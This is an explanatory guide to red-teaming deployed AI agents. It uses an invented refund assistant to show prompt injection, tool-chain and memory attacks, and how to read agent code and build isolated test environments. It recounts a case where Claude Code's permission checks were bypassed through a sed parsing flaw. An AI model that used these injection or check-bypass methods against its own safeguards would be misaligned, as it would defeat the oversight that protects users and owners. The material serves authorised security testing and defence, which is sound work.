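# Red-teaming deployed AI agents by reading their code and building disposable test environments

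## Deployed AI agents and the kinds of testing they undergo

Red-teaming an AI agent means attacking it with the owner's permission, as a hostile outsider or a dishonest customer might, in order to find its weaknesses before such a person does. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so that it can act over several steps as well as write text. Companies now use agents to answer customer email, edit software and operate web browsers. Around the model sits a layer of ordinary software, the scaffold, which assembles the text that goes to the model, offers it tools, checks permissions and stores memory. (Many papers call this layer the "harness".)

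Testers can read the scaffold's code and follow a customer's email through it line by line, which nobody can do with the billions of numerical parameters that produce a model's behaviour. They can also run an isolated copy of the scaffold with a fake payment system and fake customers, then destroy the copy.

### One request, from email to refund

In an invented example, a shop runs a refund assistant that reads customer email, looks up orders, issues refunds of up to 100 euros without approval and keeps notes between sessions. A customer writes that a 40-euro kettle arrived cracked and asks for the money back.

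The scaffold first builds the prompt, the full text that the model will receive, from the shop's standing instructions (the system prompt), descriptions of the available tools, notes from earlier sessions and the customer's email. The model responds with text that requests a tool call, in this case an order lookup. The request has no effect outside the model until the scaffold runs it. A permission check, which is code in the scaffold, allows the call, refuses it or refers it to a person. The shop allows every lookup, so the scaffold runs this one, adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again. The model then requests a refund of 40 euros. The amount is within the shop's limit, so the check allows the call and the payment system sends the money. If the kettle had cost 140 euros, the check would have referred the refund to a member of staff. Finally, the model drafts a reply to the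 customer and a short note about the case. The scaffold stores the note and loads it into the prompt at the next session.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, where a single turn of conversation can include hundreds of tool calls. The loop's code can be very short. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (Valente, 2026) presents a small coding agent built for teaching and research, whose loop takes up 18 of the program's 1,471 lines. Most of the other lines prepare prompts, run tools and check the changes that the model proposes.

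The model keeps nothing from one call to the next. *Phronix* (2026), a paper on how agents learn, explains that the model has only what the caller puts back into the prompt. The refund assistant "remembers" a customer because the scaffold stored text and pasted it into a later prompt. So if a hostile email influences a stored note on Monday, the model receives that note on Tuesday with the rest of the prompt.

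The shop could write its 100-euro limit into the system prompt, as a sentence telling the model to stay below 100 euros, or into the permission check, as a comparison between two numbers. A clever email might lead the model to disregard the sentence, but it has no effect on the comparison. Anthropic makes this distinction in the documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, where the software enforces the permission rules and instructions in the prompt only shape what the model attempts. Claude Code applies prohibitions first, then rules that require a person's approval, then permissions, so a broad prohibition overrides a narrow permission.

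Some agents lack such checks. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, found that some had essentially no safety controls while others had several layers. Practitioners who sell security tests of agents write on Mondaq that the failure they find most often is safety rules that exist only as prompt text. Coded checks can also cover less than an owner assumes. The sandbox (a restricted area for running programs) that Bolin describes applies to Codex's own command tool, but tools from outside providers have to enforce their own limits.

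### Prompt injection

The shop's instructions and a stranger's email both reach the model as text in the same prompt. Developers can label each part with a role and rank the roles, as OpenAI does for Codex, but the ranking works only as far as the model follows it. Attackers can exploit this through prompt injection, which is text that makes a model follow their instructions.

In a direct injection, the attacker addresses the agent. For example, a museum's website chatbot might drop its usual duties and answer only in rhyme because a visitor told it to. In an indirect injection, the attacker's instructions are in content that the agent reads while working. A customer emailing about a late parcel might add a line asking the refund assistant to end its next note with the name of a fruit. If the note ends with "banana", the customer has steered the assistant. That change is harmless, but the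 assistant can also send money, so a similar injection could cause an improper payment.

The shop can't solve this by having the model ignore every request in an email, because customers request refunds by email. The model has to act on some of what strangers write and disregard the rest. *ClawSafety* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on agents, suggests that current models do this unreliably. On average across the models it tested, injections succeeded 60.5% of the time through email, 38.4% through web pages, and 69.4% through "skills", the instruction files that an agent loads for particular tasks.

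### Why the same model can be safe in one agent and unsafe in another

Two versions of the refund assistant could use the same model with different scaffolds. The first scaffold pastes the email into the prompt without a label and passes every refund request directly to the payment system. The second labels the email as outside material and checks the refund amount. If an email tricks the model into requesting a 900-euro refund, the first shop loses 900 euros, while the second shop's staff get a request for approval.

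Bai, Duan and colleagues (2026) measured such differences in *HarnessRisk*. They wrote 128 legitimate tasks, each with a hostile instruction somewhere in the material, and ran each task three times in every combination of model and scaffold. Attacks on one model, GLM-5.2, succeeded in 54.7% of runs in the OpenClaw scaffold and 12.6% in Nanobot. In one case the model released login credentials in OpenClaw but rejected the corresponding request in Nanobot. A second language model judged the outcomes, and on a sample it agreed with fixed rules about attack success 89.7% of the time, so judging errors are unlikely to explain a gap of 42 points. Bai and colleagues suspect the gap arises because the scaffolds present the source and authorisation of material differently, but they caution that single runs can't establish this.

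Other studies found smaller differences between scaffolds, and some results conflict. *ClawSafety* found a range of only 40.0% to 48.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 across scaffolds, with OpenClaw the safest and Nanobot the least safe. But Nanobot was safer than OpenClaw for all four models that Bai and colleagues ran in both. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that two of three scaffold designs barely changed models' scores on safety tests, while the third, which splits a task into pieces and merges the answers, clearly lowered them on average. The third design's effect also varied by model. On a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, it lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 percentage points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

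*Trojan Horse* (2026), which attacked coding agents through doctored code repositories, goes further and concludes that the model mainly determines an agent's security and the scaffold only adjusts it. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Matters*, tested agents that operate web browsers and found significant effects from the model, the scaffold and the interaction between them. These studies used different attacks and don't settle which component matters more. The interaction is important to a tester because a model's good score in someone else's scaffold is weak evidence that the refund assistant is secure, and the shop's results may no longer hold when it changes the model.

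### Why two runs of the same agent differ

An agent may behave differently from one run to the next even when the model, scaffold and email stay the same. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, sampling each from a set of probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the sampling is, but turning it down to zero does not guarantee identical output. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (2026), a study of removing patients' details from medical records, gives three reasons: rounding in parallel arithmetic depends on the order of the operations, cloud services send requests to different hardware, and one changed token near the start of a long output can change everything after it. In an agent, a changed token may also mean a different tool call, which returns a different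 result and so changes the next prompt.

How much an agent's results vary between runs depends on the model and the task. Over three runs, *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026) got the same outcome every time on 93% of tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5, but on only 78–79% with two other models. *ARIA* (2026), which used an agent to test car infotainment systems, repeated six scenarios five times each. Three scenarios gave the same outcome every time, and one produced all three possible outcomes, mostly because some runs never reached a verdict. Averages can hide this variation. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) notes that two runs of a web agent can have nearly the same overall success rate and still disagree on many individual tasks.

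None of these three studies involved attacks, so their percentages don't apply to security tests. But a tester still learns very little from a single refusal. If an attack works one time in ten, and the attempts are independent, five attempts in a row will all fail about 59% of the time.

### How red-teaming reached agents

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the term "red team" to the war games of the nineteenth-century Prussian army, in which blue pieces stood for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. American planners used the same colours in Cold War simulations. In the 1980s the National Security Agency set up red teams to look for weaknesses in classified computer systems, and in the 1990s organisations hired "tiger teams" for similar work.

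AI companies took up the practice much later. OpenAI has used outside testers since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022, according to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025). In 2023, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted what was then the largest AI red-teaming exercise. A US executive order that year, since revoked, defined AI red-teaming broadly enough to include searching for discriminatory outputs. Feffer and Sinha (2024) found in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* that the term's meaning and its relation to the older practice in computer security were still unsettled.

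Much of this early work targeted the model alone, and Majumdar and colleagues criticise it for neglecting the systems in which models operate. Microsoft's testers had already moved towards testing complete systems, and *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) describes their aim as emulating real attacks on them. Testing the complete system is even more important for agents, because the harm may be a payment or a deleted file, which a transcript of the conversation may not show.

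### Four kinds of testing

The term "red-teaming" is still used broadly. *Reality Check* (2025) applies it even to members of the public trying out a system under controlled conditions. For agents, it is more useful to define red-teaming narrowly, as authorised testing in which people act as an adversary and adapt to what they learn about the target. It differs from related kinds of testing in who chooses the tests, when they choose them and what the results can show.

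| Kind of testing | Who chooses the tests | When | What a result claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Testers in the role of an adversary | During the work, as they learn about the target | An attacker with this access could cause this harm |
| Penetration testing | Security testers within an agreed scope | Partly beforehand, partly during the work | These routes lead past the system's security features |
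| Benchmark evaluation | The benchmark's designers | Before the target is known | The target fails this share of these cases |
| Checklist audit | The authors of a standard, or the client | Before anyone examines the target | The target meets or misses each item on the list |

The first two rows overlap. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, describes a *red team* as a group that emulates an adversary against a whole organisation and also demonstrates what works for the defenders. Its *penetration testing* entry collects several definitions, most of which concern getting around the security features of a particular system. A test of the refund assistant could easily be both. Neither kind of test can show that an agent is secure, because other testers, or the same ones with more time or access, might find a flaw that the first test missed.

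Benchmarks allow comparison because every target faces the same cases, but for that reason no case tests the particular way this shop stores its notes. Benchmark scores also need careful interpretation. Wu and colleagues point out that an attack may fail because the agent isn't capable enough to carry out the harmful action. They therefore pair each attack with a harmless version of the same task, and count a failed attack as a defence only if the agent can do the harmless version.

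Some developers see red-teaming mainly as preparation for such measurement. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) quotes Anthropic describing it as a "qualitative approach" that can precede automated, quantitative evaluation. Promptfoo's *How to red team LLM Agents*, a guide from the makers of a testing tool, describes a fault in which a support agent issues a refund without confirming who owns the account. Once a red team has found such a fault, the developers can turn it into a fixed test and run it after every change.

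Checklists and red-teaming can meet as well: NIST SP 800-53, a US catalogue of security controls, lists red-team exercises among its items.

### How much the tester can see

In a black-box test, the tester sees only what an ordinary user sees. A black-box tester of the refund assistant would send emails and watch for replies and refunds. A white-box tester also reads the scaffold's code, the system prompt, the tool definitions and the settings. Grey-box access is anything in between. The shop might supply a list of tools and the traces (the recorded sequences of messages, tool calls and results) but withhold the code. These terms are used loosely, and Promptfoo lists testing with traces as "glass box".

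Black-box testing can find serious flaws. The practitioners on Mondaq had only the chat window of a consumer assistant and still gained full control of the environment in which it ran. But a black-box tester has to guess at causes. Promptfoo describes an agent with a content filter followed by a privilege check. Attacks stopped at different points looked the same from outside, but the traces showed which control had stopped each one. A tester who has the code can also look for actions that no control covers.

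Outsiders can get the code for only some products. Valente notes that the makers of Codex, OpenCode and Aider publish their source, while the makers of Claude Code and Cursor do not. An owner who commissions a test can give the testers whatever it has, which for the refund assistant includes the entire scaffold. The model usually runs on another company's servers, so even a white-box test of the assistant treats the model as a black box.

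## Agreeing the scope and reading the agent's code

Before the testers open the refund assistant's code, the shop has to agree with them what they may do.

### Written permission and its limits

Security testers call this agreement the rules of engagement, which NIST (2008) defines as the detailed guidelines and constraints for carrying out a security test. The document authorises testers to do things the organisation normally forbids, such as breaking into its systems.

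NIST's full guide to security testing is much older than AI agents, but most of its advice applies to them unchanged. In a signed document, the organisation being tested lists the systems that testers may examine and those they must leave alone, such as a payroll database that is too important to risk. The document also states unambiguously which kinds of testing are permitted and prohibited, and how testers will store, send and eventually delete the data they collect. A tester who wants to go beyond these limits needs permission, normally in writing, from whoever signed the document.

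For the refund assistant, the shop would probably give the red team access to the scaffold's code, the system prompt, the tool definitions, the settings and a copy of the notes that uses invented customers, but not to the live payment system or real customers' mailboxes.

An agent needs a more exact description than most software, because a new model or an old note in its memory can change how it behaves. *Adversarial Evaluation Needs Rules of Engagement*, an essay from the research group TAIRC, recommends recording the version of the model and the application, the connected tools, the state of the memory, the user's role and the sampling settings. Without this record, the shop may be unable to tell whether a finding applies to the assistant its customers use. To keep detailed rules from making testers predictable, the essay suggests fixing the target, the testers' authority and the safety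 limits in advance but leaving the choice of attacks open.

### Other companies' systems

The refund assistant depends on three outside companies, which host its email, process its payments and run its model. The shop can't authorise attacks on any of them. NIST's guide notes that when part of a system sits on someone else's network, the network's owner usually has to consent in writing too. GitLab's *Red Team Rules of Engagement* cover outside systems that GitLab uses for business, but add that testing these often requires the owners' permission.

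OpenAI (2026) sets a similar condition in its Safety Bug Bounty, which pays outsiders who report safety flaws. Anyone who tests for flaws involving the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside tools, has to comply with every third party's terms of service. The simplest solution for the shop is to replace the email and payment services with fakes, as the next section describes, and to check that the model provider's terms allow hostile prompts.

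Researchers without a contract may still have some protection if the company offers a safe harbour, a public promise not to take legal action against good-faith research. In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), which hosts bug bounties for other organisations, introduced a safe harbour for research on AI systems. HackerOne points out that adopting it doesn't change which systems are in scope. A safe harbour also applies only to the company that offers it, so one from the shop would not protect a researcher who attacked the payment company.

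Scope rules can also set a standard of evidence. OpenAI's programme accepts a report of a hijacked agent only if the attack works at least half the time. That may be sensible for a company with many reports to sort, but it would be too strict for the shop. An attack that works one time in ten is still a threat, because an attacker can easily send ten emails.

### When to stop

Testers sometimes find or cause a real emergency. NIST gives the example of a tester who discovers an actual intruder in the network, and asks the organisation to decide beforehand whether testing should stop and who may restart it. It generally recommends stopping until the organisation has dealt with the incident, although in many cases only the work on the affected systems has to pause. TAIRC's essay adds the question of whether testers may keep exploring a serious flaw once they have confirmed it, or should save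 the evidence and wait.

The shop could require testing to stop if real money moves, a real customer's data appears, or a test email reaches someone outside the test. Any tester may stop the work, and the shop's head of payments decides when it resumes.

### The attacker to imitate

The rules should also include a threat model, a statement of who might attack, what they can reach and what they want. *Make Agent Defeat Agent* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the attacker is a malicious user who can only send requests to the agent, as any other user would. It also assumes that the developers are honest and the agent's surroundings are intact. *ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) also considers attackers who plant text in web pages, files or database records that the agent will read. It excludes anyone who can alter the agent's code or already holds the developers' secrets.

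A suitable attacker for the refund assistant is a dishonest customer who can place orders and send any number of emails but has no staff account. This person wants either money or information about other customers. An attack that works only for someone who can edit the system prompt is outside this threat model, and the shop would need a separate one for dishonest employees. Testers can also use the threat model to decide where to start reading, because a dangerous function matters much more if a customer's email can reach it.

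### A reading order

A large scaffold may contain hundreds of files. The tester can save time by reading them in the order that data moves through them, from the point where a stranger's text enters to the point where the agent acts on the world. The table shows this order for the refund assistant.

| What to read | What the tester learns | What the refund assistant's code shows |
|---|---|---|
| Entry points | Who can get text into the agent | A public mailbox accepts email from any address |
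| Prompt assembly | Which texts reach the model together, and with what labels | The email carries an "outside material" label; stored notes carry none |
| Tool list | What the model can request, and which details it chooses | Order lookup (the model chooses the order number) and refund (the model chooses the order number and the amount) |
| Permission checks | Which calls run, fail or wait for a person | Every lookup runs; a refund waits for staff only if it exceeds 100 euros |
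| Execution | What happens after a call passes the check | The refund goes to the card that paid for the order |
| Memory | What the agent keeps, and who receives it later | One file of notes serves all customers and enters every prompt |
| Configuration files | Which settings can weaken a control | The 100-euro limit is a number in a settings file |
| Credentials | What the agent's accounts could do beyond its tools | The payment key works for any amount |
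| Network calls | Where data leaves the system | Data goes to the email host, the payment company and the model provider |

The tester should read the permission checks most carefully, to learn what each check compares, what it ignores, and what happens when it doesn't recognise a tool or stops with an error. Configuration files come later in the reading order, but they can override everything read before them. If a settings file can raise the refund limit, anyone who can edit that file can raise the limit.

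*OpenClaw Threat Model* (Huang, 2026) gives such a map for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people use through messaging apps. It links each threat to particular files or folders in the code. For instance, it links hostile messages to the folder that handles messaging channels, and misuse of commands to the file that defines the command-line tools. The map also records that OpenClaw keeps some login credentials in unencrypted files, and that its control service by default accepts connections only from the same computer.

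Entries in a map like this are places to look and don't show that an attack works. Occasionally, though, reading the code is enough to settle a question. OpenClaw gives new contacts a pairing code of eight characters from an alphabet of 29, which makes about 500 billion codes. Each code expires after an hour, and a channel can have only three pending requests at once. An attacker who guesses codes therefore has almost no chance, and a tester can spend the time elsewhere.

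### Tracing a path through the model

Once testers have a map, they look for paths on it from sources to sinks. A source is a place where untrusted data enters the program, and a sink is an operation where that data could do harm. In ordinary software, a tester can follow the data line by line. For example, if a web form asks for a delivery address and the program later uses the address in a database command, the tester follows it through every function in between and checks whether any of them removes dangerous characters.

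In an agent, this trail of code stops at the model. The scaffold puts the email about the cracked kettle into the prompt, and the model then requests a refund of 40 euros, but no line of code connects the customer's words to that amount. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that language models may become a new source of untrusted input for existing software sinks.

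The cautious way to continue the trace is to assume that any text in the prompt may influence any call the model makes. The refund assistant's prompt contains text from three untrusted sources: the email, the stored notes and the order records, which include delivery instructions that customers typed. The model's output can lead to four results: a lookup, a refund, a reply and a new note. Under this assumption, there are twelve paths to consider.

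The tester can then rule some of them out by reading the code between the model and each sink to see whether the model or the scaffold sets each value. The refund assistant's scaffold takes the card details from the order itself, so no wording in an email can send an order's refund to a different card. The model does choose the amount, so that path stays open, and the 100-euro check is the only safeguard on it.

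Working backwards is often quicker, because most programs have fewer sinks than sources. Liu and colleagues found a flaw, since fixed by the developers, in a popular open-source agent. One of the agent's tools, which searched documents, passed part of the incoming text to a function that runs text as program code. Someone reading forwards could easily miss this, because the scaffold picked the tool by a name in the model's output and no line called the tool directly. Tracing back from the dangerous function to whatever could reach it would lead to the user's message.

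A path may also run through several tools. In an example from Wu, Nan and colleagues, a user asks a coding agent to find a fix for a bug. The agent searches the web, downloads a file, saves it and runs it. Each step is reasonable for the task, but together they let a stranger with a web page run a program on the user's computer. Sometimes one tool's output goes straight into the next. In other cases it is stored in a file or database until a later step reads it, so the tester has to match everything the agent writes with everything it later reads.

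Wu, Nan and colleagues built a program that searches for such chains and ran it on 20 open-source agents with 998 tools in total. It confirmed 365 flaws in 19 of the agents, and 302 of them needed more than one tool. The researchers conclude that most real risks come from combinations of tools. Their program was designed to look for combinations, so the exact share may not hold for flaws in general, but the result is a good reason to examine tools together as well as individually.

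### Trust boundaries and hypotheses for the refund assistant

A trust boundary is a point where data passes between parts of a system that are trusted differently. Testers usually draw these boundaries as lines across a diagram of the data's path, because a missing check does most harm there. The refund assistant has five:

- **Mailbox to prompt:** a stranger's text joins the shop's own instructions.
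- **Model to permission check:** a request that the stranger may have influenced meets the shop's rules.
- **Permission check to payment system:** the request now carries the authority of the shop's payment key.
- **Notes to later prompts:** text from one customer's session enters another customer's session.
- **Assistant to customer:** information from the shop's records leaves in a reply.

The tester compares each boundary with the code map and writes hypotheses about what could go wrong. A useful hypothesis identifies the missing control and makes a prediction that a test could disprove. This comparison produces three hypotheses for the refund assistant.

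The permission check compares each refund with a 100-euro limit but doesn't add up earlier refunds for the same order. The tester therefore predicts that a customer can get two 90-euro refunds on one order without either request going to staff. The prediction is wrong if any part of the system stops the second payment or refers it to a person.

The lookup tool accepts any order number, and no code checks that the order belongs to the sender of the email. The tester predicts that a customer who quotes a stranger's order number can receive details of the stranger's purchase. If replies never contain such details over many attempts, the model may be leaving them out, but the missing check is still a weakness.

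The scaffold adds every stored note to every later prompt without a label, so the tester predicts that one customer's email can change how the assistant treats another customer. To test this harmlessly, the tester could put a made-up word in one customer's email on Monday and try to get the assistant to use it in a reply to a different customer on Tuesday.

Some of these hypotheses depend on the model more than others. The tester can check half of the split-refund hypothesis without any model, by sending the permission check two requests for 90 euros and seeing whether it allows both. The check is ordinary code, so it runs almost instantly and returns the same result every time. A security tester used this approach on a commercial agent in 2025.

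### A case from SpecterOps

A client asked SpecterOps, a security firm, to show the risks of letting employees use MCP servers, which supply tools to agents. Adam Chester, who works at the firm, wanted to know whether a server on the internet could make an employee's computer run a program, as he recounts in *An Evening with Claude (Code)* (Chester, 2025). He chose Claude Code as his target. An MCP server can feed text to an agent, so prompt injection was a plausible first step, but he also needed a command that Claude Code would run without asking the user.

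Chester had expected the source code to be public, but version 2.0.25 came as a single JavaScript file that Anthropic had obfuscated, scrambling its names and structure to make it hard to read. He first looked for earlier work by other researchers and found an article about an older release and an analysis of an earlier flaw. Both were helpful starting points, but the program had changed a lot since then. A tool for unscrambling JavaScript made the file smaller but not easy to follow. The program also closed itself when he ran it under a debugger, a tool for pausing and inspecting a program, so he had to switch off that protection.

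Since he couldn't read the whole file in order, he searched it for signs of the function he wanted. He soon found a list of text patterns for commands that Claude Code appeared to treat as safe, which matched the earlier researcher's description. He then prompted Claude Code to run commands that fitted the patterns, but some still triggered a request for approval, so the list was evidently not the only control.

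To find the others, Chester routed the program's network traffic through a proxy and read what it sent. He found that Claude Code passed some commands to a second, smaller model to identify the basic command and flag signs of tampering. The program also reported failed checks to Anthropic, with a code identifying each check. These facts weren't obvious from the pattern list, and they gave him a much better picture of how the program reached a decision.

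Progress was still slow. Chester spent several hours testing ideas, each of which required a new prompt and a wait for the model's response. So he went back to the code, looked for everything that referred to the pattern list, and found more patterns elsewhere in the file. He then paused the program in the middle of a decision and traced the chain of functions that had led there, until he reached one that took a single input, the command that the model wanted to run. He could call this function himself, which let him test commands against the security checks without involving the model.

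Chester also mapped the agent's tools to decide what to test. He listed 19, each with its own permission function that can deny a call, allow it, ask the user, or pass it on for further checks. Five tools always allowed the call, two always asked, two always passed the decision on, and one left it to whatever task it launched. The other nine decided based on the details of the request. These nine are the most interesting to an attacker, who may be able to influence the text their decisions depend on. Chester concentrated on the tool that runs commands, particularly a text-editing command with its own small language that any check would have difficulty interpreting correctly.

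The public advisory, OSV's *@anthropic-ai/claude-code has Sed Command Validation Bypass that Allows Arbitrary File Writes* (2025), describes the resulting flaw as a parsing error that let commands bypass a read-only check and write to any file on the user's computer. It rates the severity 8.7 out of 10. The flaw is listed as CVE-2025-64755 in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities.

Chester contacted Anthropic on 24 October 2025 and received automatic replies that directed him to a reporting platform. He reached an internal team on 28 October, and Anthropic released a fix in version 2.0.31 on 31 October. The advisory followed on 20 November and his article on 21 November.

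Calling the permission function directly was fast, and it tested whether the scaffold would allow a dangerous command separately from whether the model would request one. A tester who only sends prompts may never notice a broken check if the model refuses to request the command. But a direct call can't show that a real attack would work, because an attacker still has to get the model to make the request.

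### Automating the search

Chester examined one program by hand. Liu and colleagues automated a similar combination of reading code and running it in a tool called AgentFuzz, which they presented at USENIX Security in 2025. AgentFuzz starts with a list of dangerous functions, such as those that run code or query a database, and finds every place where an agent's code calls one. It then works backwards through the program from each call and collects the names of the functions and classes along the way.

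A language model then reads the names and writes an ordinary request that should lead the agent to that part of the code. AgentFuzz sends the request, records which functions run, and scores how close the attempt came to the sink, in the code and in meaning. It rewrites the higher-scoring requests and tries again, for up to five minutes per sink. It reports a flaw only if a test value reaches the dangerous function.

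Liu and colleagues ran AgentFuzz on 20 popular open-source agents and found 828 calls to dangerous functions. The tool reported 34 previously unknown flaws in 14 of the agents, and a manual review confirmed them all. The conference abstract and the paper's main results table give 23 as the number of identifiers in the public vulnerability catalogue, but another passage in the paper gives 27.

An older tool, LLMSmith, shows how misleading code analysis can be when nobody runs the program. LLMSmith looks for a chain of function calls from a user's input to a sink. On the same 20 agents, it found 10 real flaws and raised 332 false alarms. Some of those chains ended at functions whose inputs no user could control, some passed through a custom check that LLMSmith didn't recognise, and others didn't exist. It also missed 25 flaws. In nine cases it couldn't follow the chain through an indirect call,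 as in the document-search flaw. In the other 16, the dangerous function wasn't on its list.

AgentFuzz misses flaws too. Liu and colleagues report that it found 34 of 35 known flaws, but that set contains only flaws that one of the two tools had found. They also checked by hand a random sample of 83 calls that AgentFuzz had cleared, and one was vulnerable. At that rate, about ten of all the calls it cleared would be vulnerable, though a single case is a weak basis for an estimate. In the missed case, the agent stored an attacker's text during one interaction and used it dangerously in the next. The refund assistant's carried-over notes pose a similar problem, so the shop shouldn't expect a tool of this kind to find it.

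The list of sinks also limits what such a search can find. Some attacks need no dangerous function because they only make an agent use up computing resources or money. *Autonomy Comes with Costs* applied a similar method to this problem and found 36 flaws in 16 of 20 open-source agents. For the refund assistant, a tester might add every paid model call to the list.

### Working without the source code

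A tester without the source code can still reverse-engineer any program that runs on a user's own computer, as Chester did, if the rules of engagement and the licence allow it. If the agent runs entirely on its owner's servers, the tester has no program to examine and has to build a provisional map from documentation, published tool descriptions, earlier advisories and the agent's behaviour.

The most informative experiments change one thing at a time. An outsider could email the refund assistant to ask for 99 euros, then send an otherwise identical email asking for 101 euros. If only the larger request goes to staff, there is probably a limit at 100 euros. The limit might be in the permission check or only in a sentence of the system prompt that the model usually follows. Rewording the email may help to tell which, because a single unapproved refund of 101 euros would show that no reliable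 check exists. But if the limit holds 50 times in a row, the tester still can't exclude a failure rate of up to about 6%. A tester with the code could settle the question by checking whether it compares the refund amount with the limit.

For this reason, an outsider's map should mark which entries the tester observed and which are guesses.

### What reading cannot show

A tester can find an instruction in the system prompt never to reveal another customer's order, but can't tell from the source code how often the model will follow it. Liu and colleagues found that agent developers tend to rely on such instructions even where a check in code would work. When the researchers turned their 34 test cases into realistic attacks, all of them worked, though 14 needed extra text to overcome the model's resistance.

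The code can't show which tools the model will choose, either. Wu, Nan and colleagues found 2,388 possible chains in their analysis, and 91.5% of the sample they checked by hand were correct. Yet their first prompts got the agents to follow the intended chain only 27% of the time. The figure rose to 95% after they repeatedly compared the agents' steps with the planned ones and corrected the prompts. A path in the code can therefore seem unreachable only because the tester hasn't yet found the right request.

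The code a tester reads may also differ from the code customers use. Security researchers at Adversa AI found a flaw in Claude Code's permission system within days of its source leaking on 31 March 2026. According to Notebookcheck's *Claude Code leak*, the leaked code already contained a repair that the public versions didn't use. The shop's testers should confirm which version is running and which settings are active before they rely on their map.

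By reading the code, the testers have therefore confirmed only part of each hypothesis about the refund assistant. They know that the permission check keeps no running total of refunds, that the lookup tool doesn't check whether an order belongs to the customer asking about it, and that Monday's notes are included in Tuesday's prompt. To learn whether the model will request a second refund, disclose a stranger's order or act on an old note, they have to run the assistant many times in an environment where it can't pay out real money.

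## Building an isolated test environment that can be thrown away

The testers need a test harness to run the refund assistant safely. A test harness is their own code and environment for running all or part of the agent under controlled conditions. It may be a few lines that call one function or a copy of the shop's whole system. The testers create it for one engagement, reset it between runs and destroy it when the engagement ends.

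### Four sizes of test harness

A larger harness can prove more but costs more to build and run. The costs below are rough estimates for a system as small as the shop's.

| Test harness | What it can prove | Cost | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| One function, called directly | Whether a check allows a particular request | Minutes to write, with almost instant results | Whether the model would ever make that request |
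| The scaffold with scripted model replies | What the whole scaffold does with a given series of requests | Hours or days to write, and almost nothing to run | How often a real model would make those requests |
| The real model with stubbed services | Whether an email can lead the model to a harmful request, and how often | Model fees and many repeated runs | Differences between the stubs and the real services |
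| A full copy on a separate virtual machine | Whether an attack works through all of the shop's own software | Days to build, plus upkeep when the shop changes its system | The outside companies, which are still fake |

The split-refund hypothesis can go through all four. A tester might call the permission check directly, as Chester did with Claude Code's, and find that it allows two 90-euro refunds on one order. The payment code that runs after the check might still stop the second refund.

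To find out, the tester writes a short program that takes the model's place. Whenever the scaffold calls the model, the program returns a prepared reply: an order lookup, then a refund of 90 euros, then another. The permission check, payment code and note-keeping all run as usual. The results stay the same from run to run unless something in the software changes. A similar script can test part of the notes hypothesis by storing a made-up word in a note during one customer's session. The tester then looks for that word in the next customer's prompt.

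The third harness uses the real model and replaces the services around it with stubs, simple stand-ins such as a fake payment system. The tester can now send emails as a dishonest customer and count how often the model requests the second refund. Testing each of the shop's three hypotheses 50 times, with about six model calls per attempt, would take about 900 calls.

A full copy runs on a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software with its own operating system. It includes everything the smaller harnesses leave out, such as the mail software that processes a message before the scaffold receives it. That software might remove the part of an email that an attack relies on.

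It usually makes sense to start with the smallest harness that could disprove a hypothesis and to move to a larger one only if the hypothesis survives. Still, the testers should spend some time in the full copy without a hypothesis, because it is the only harness where they might find a problem in a part they hadn't thought to test.

### Pinning the versions and replacing the keys

The testers first pin, or fix, the versions of the scaffold's code and software libraries, the system prompt, the tool descriptions, the settings and the model. Some providers offer a general name that always leads to their newest model, so a copy of the agent that uses this name could change overnight. The testers should request a specific model version if they can, and record the date of each run in case the provider changes something anyway.

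Next, the testers replace the credentials, because a copy that still contains the shop's payment key could send real money. They search the settings, backups and old logs for real keys and substitute fake ones that no outside service accepts.

The key for the model has to be real. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which includes rules for outside organisations that test its models' hacking skills, recommends keeping such keys outside the test environment. The shop's testers could do this with a relay, a small program on another machine that adds the key to each request and forwards the request to the provider. A spending limit on the key is also sensible, in case an attack traps the assistant in a loop.

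### Stubs and canaries

The testers then stub every service that could cause harm and leave as much of the rest real as they can.

| Part of the refund assistant | In the full copy | What the testers have to get right |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold, permission check and settings | Real | Same version and same 100-euro limit |
| System prompt and tool descriptions | Real | No added warnings and no mention of a test |
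| Model | Real, through the relay | Same version and sampling settings |
| Mailbox | Stub that stores all replies locally | Same handling of attachments and long messages |
| Order database | Real software with invented customers | Same fields, including delivery instructions |
| Payment company | Stub that records refunds but moves no money | Same refusals and error messages |
| Notes | Real code with invented notes | A realistic number of old notes |
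| Staff approvals | Real queue, with a tester acting as staff | Same information on screen as staff receive |

They also plant canaries, harmless marked items whose appearance elsewhere proves a leak. One invented customer's delivery instructions might contain the made-up word "velmorin". If the word appears in a reply to another customer, the assistant has disclosed details of someone else's order. A fake payment key in the settings file can serve the same purpose. Promptfoo's *How to Red Team Coding Agents* advises against using a canary twice, because one left over from an earlier test could make a later test appear to fail.

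### Blocking the exits and protecting the logs

The copy should have no connection to the outside world except the relay. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, which draws on the experience of the company's AI red team, lists control of outgoing traffic first among its mandatory measures. Without a network connection, someone who hijacks an agent will struggle to send data out or control the machine remotely. NVIDIA also recommends restricting the servers that translate website names into addresses, since an attacker can hide data in these lookups.

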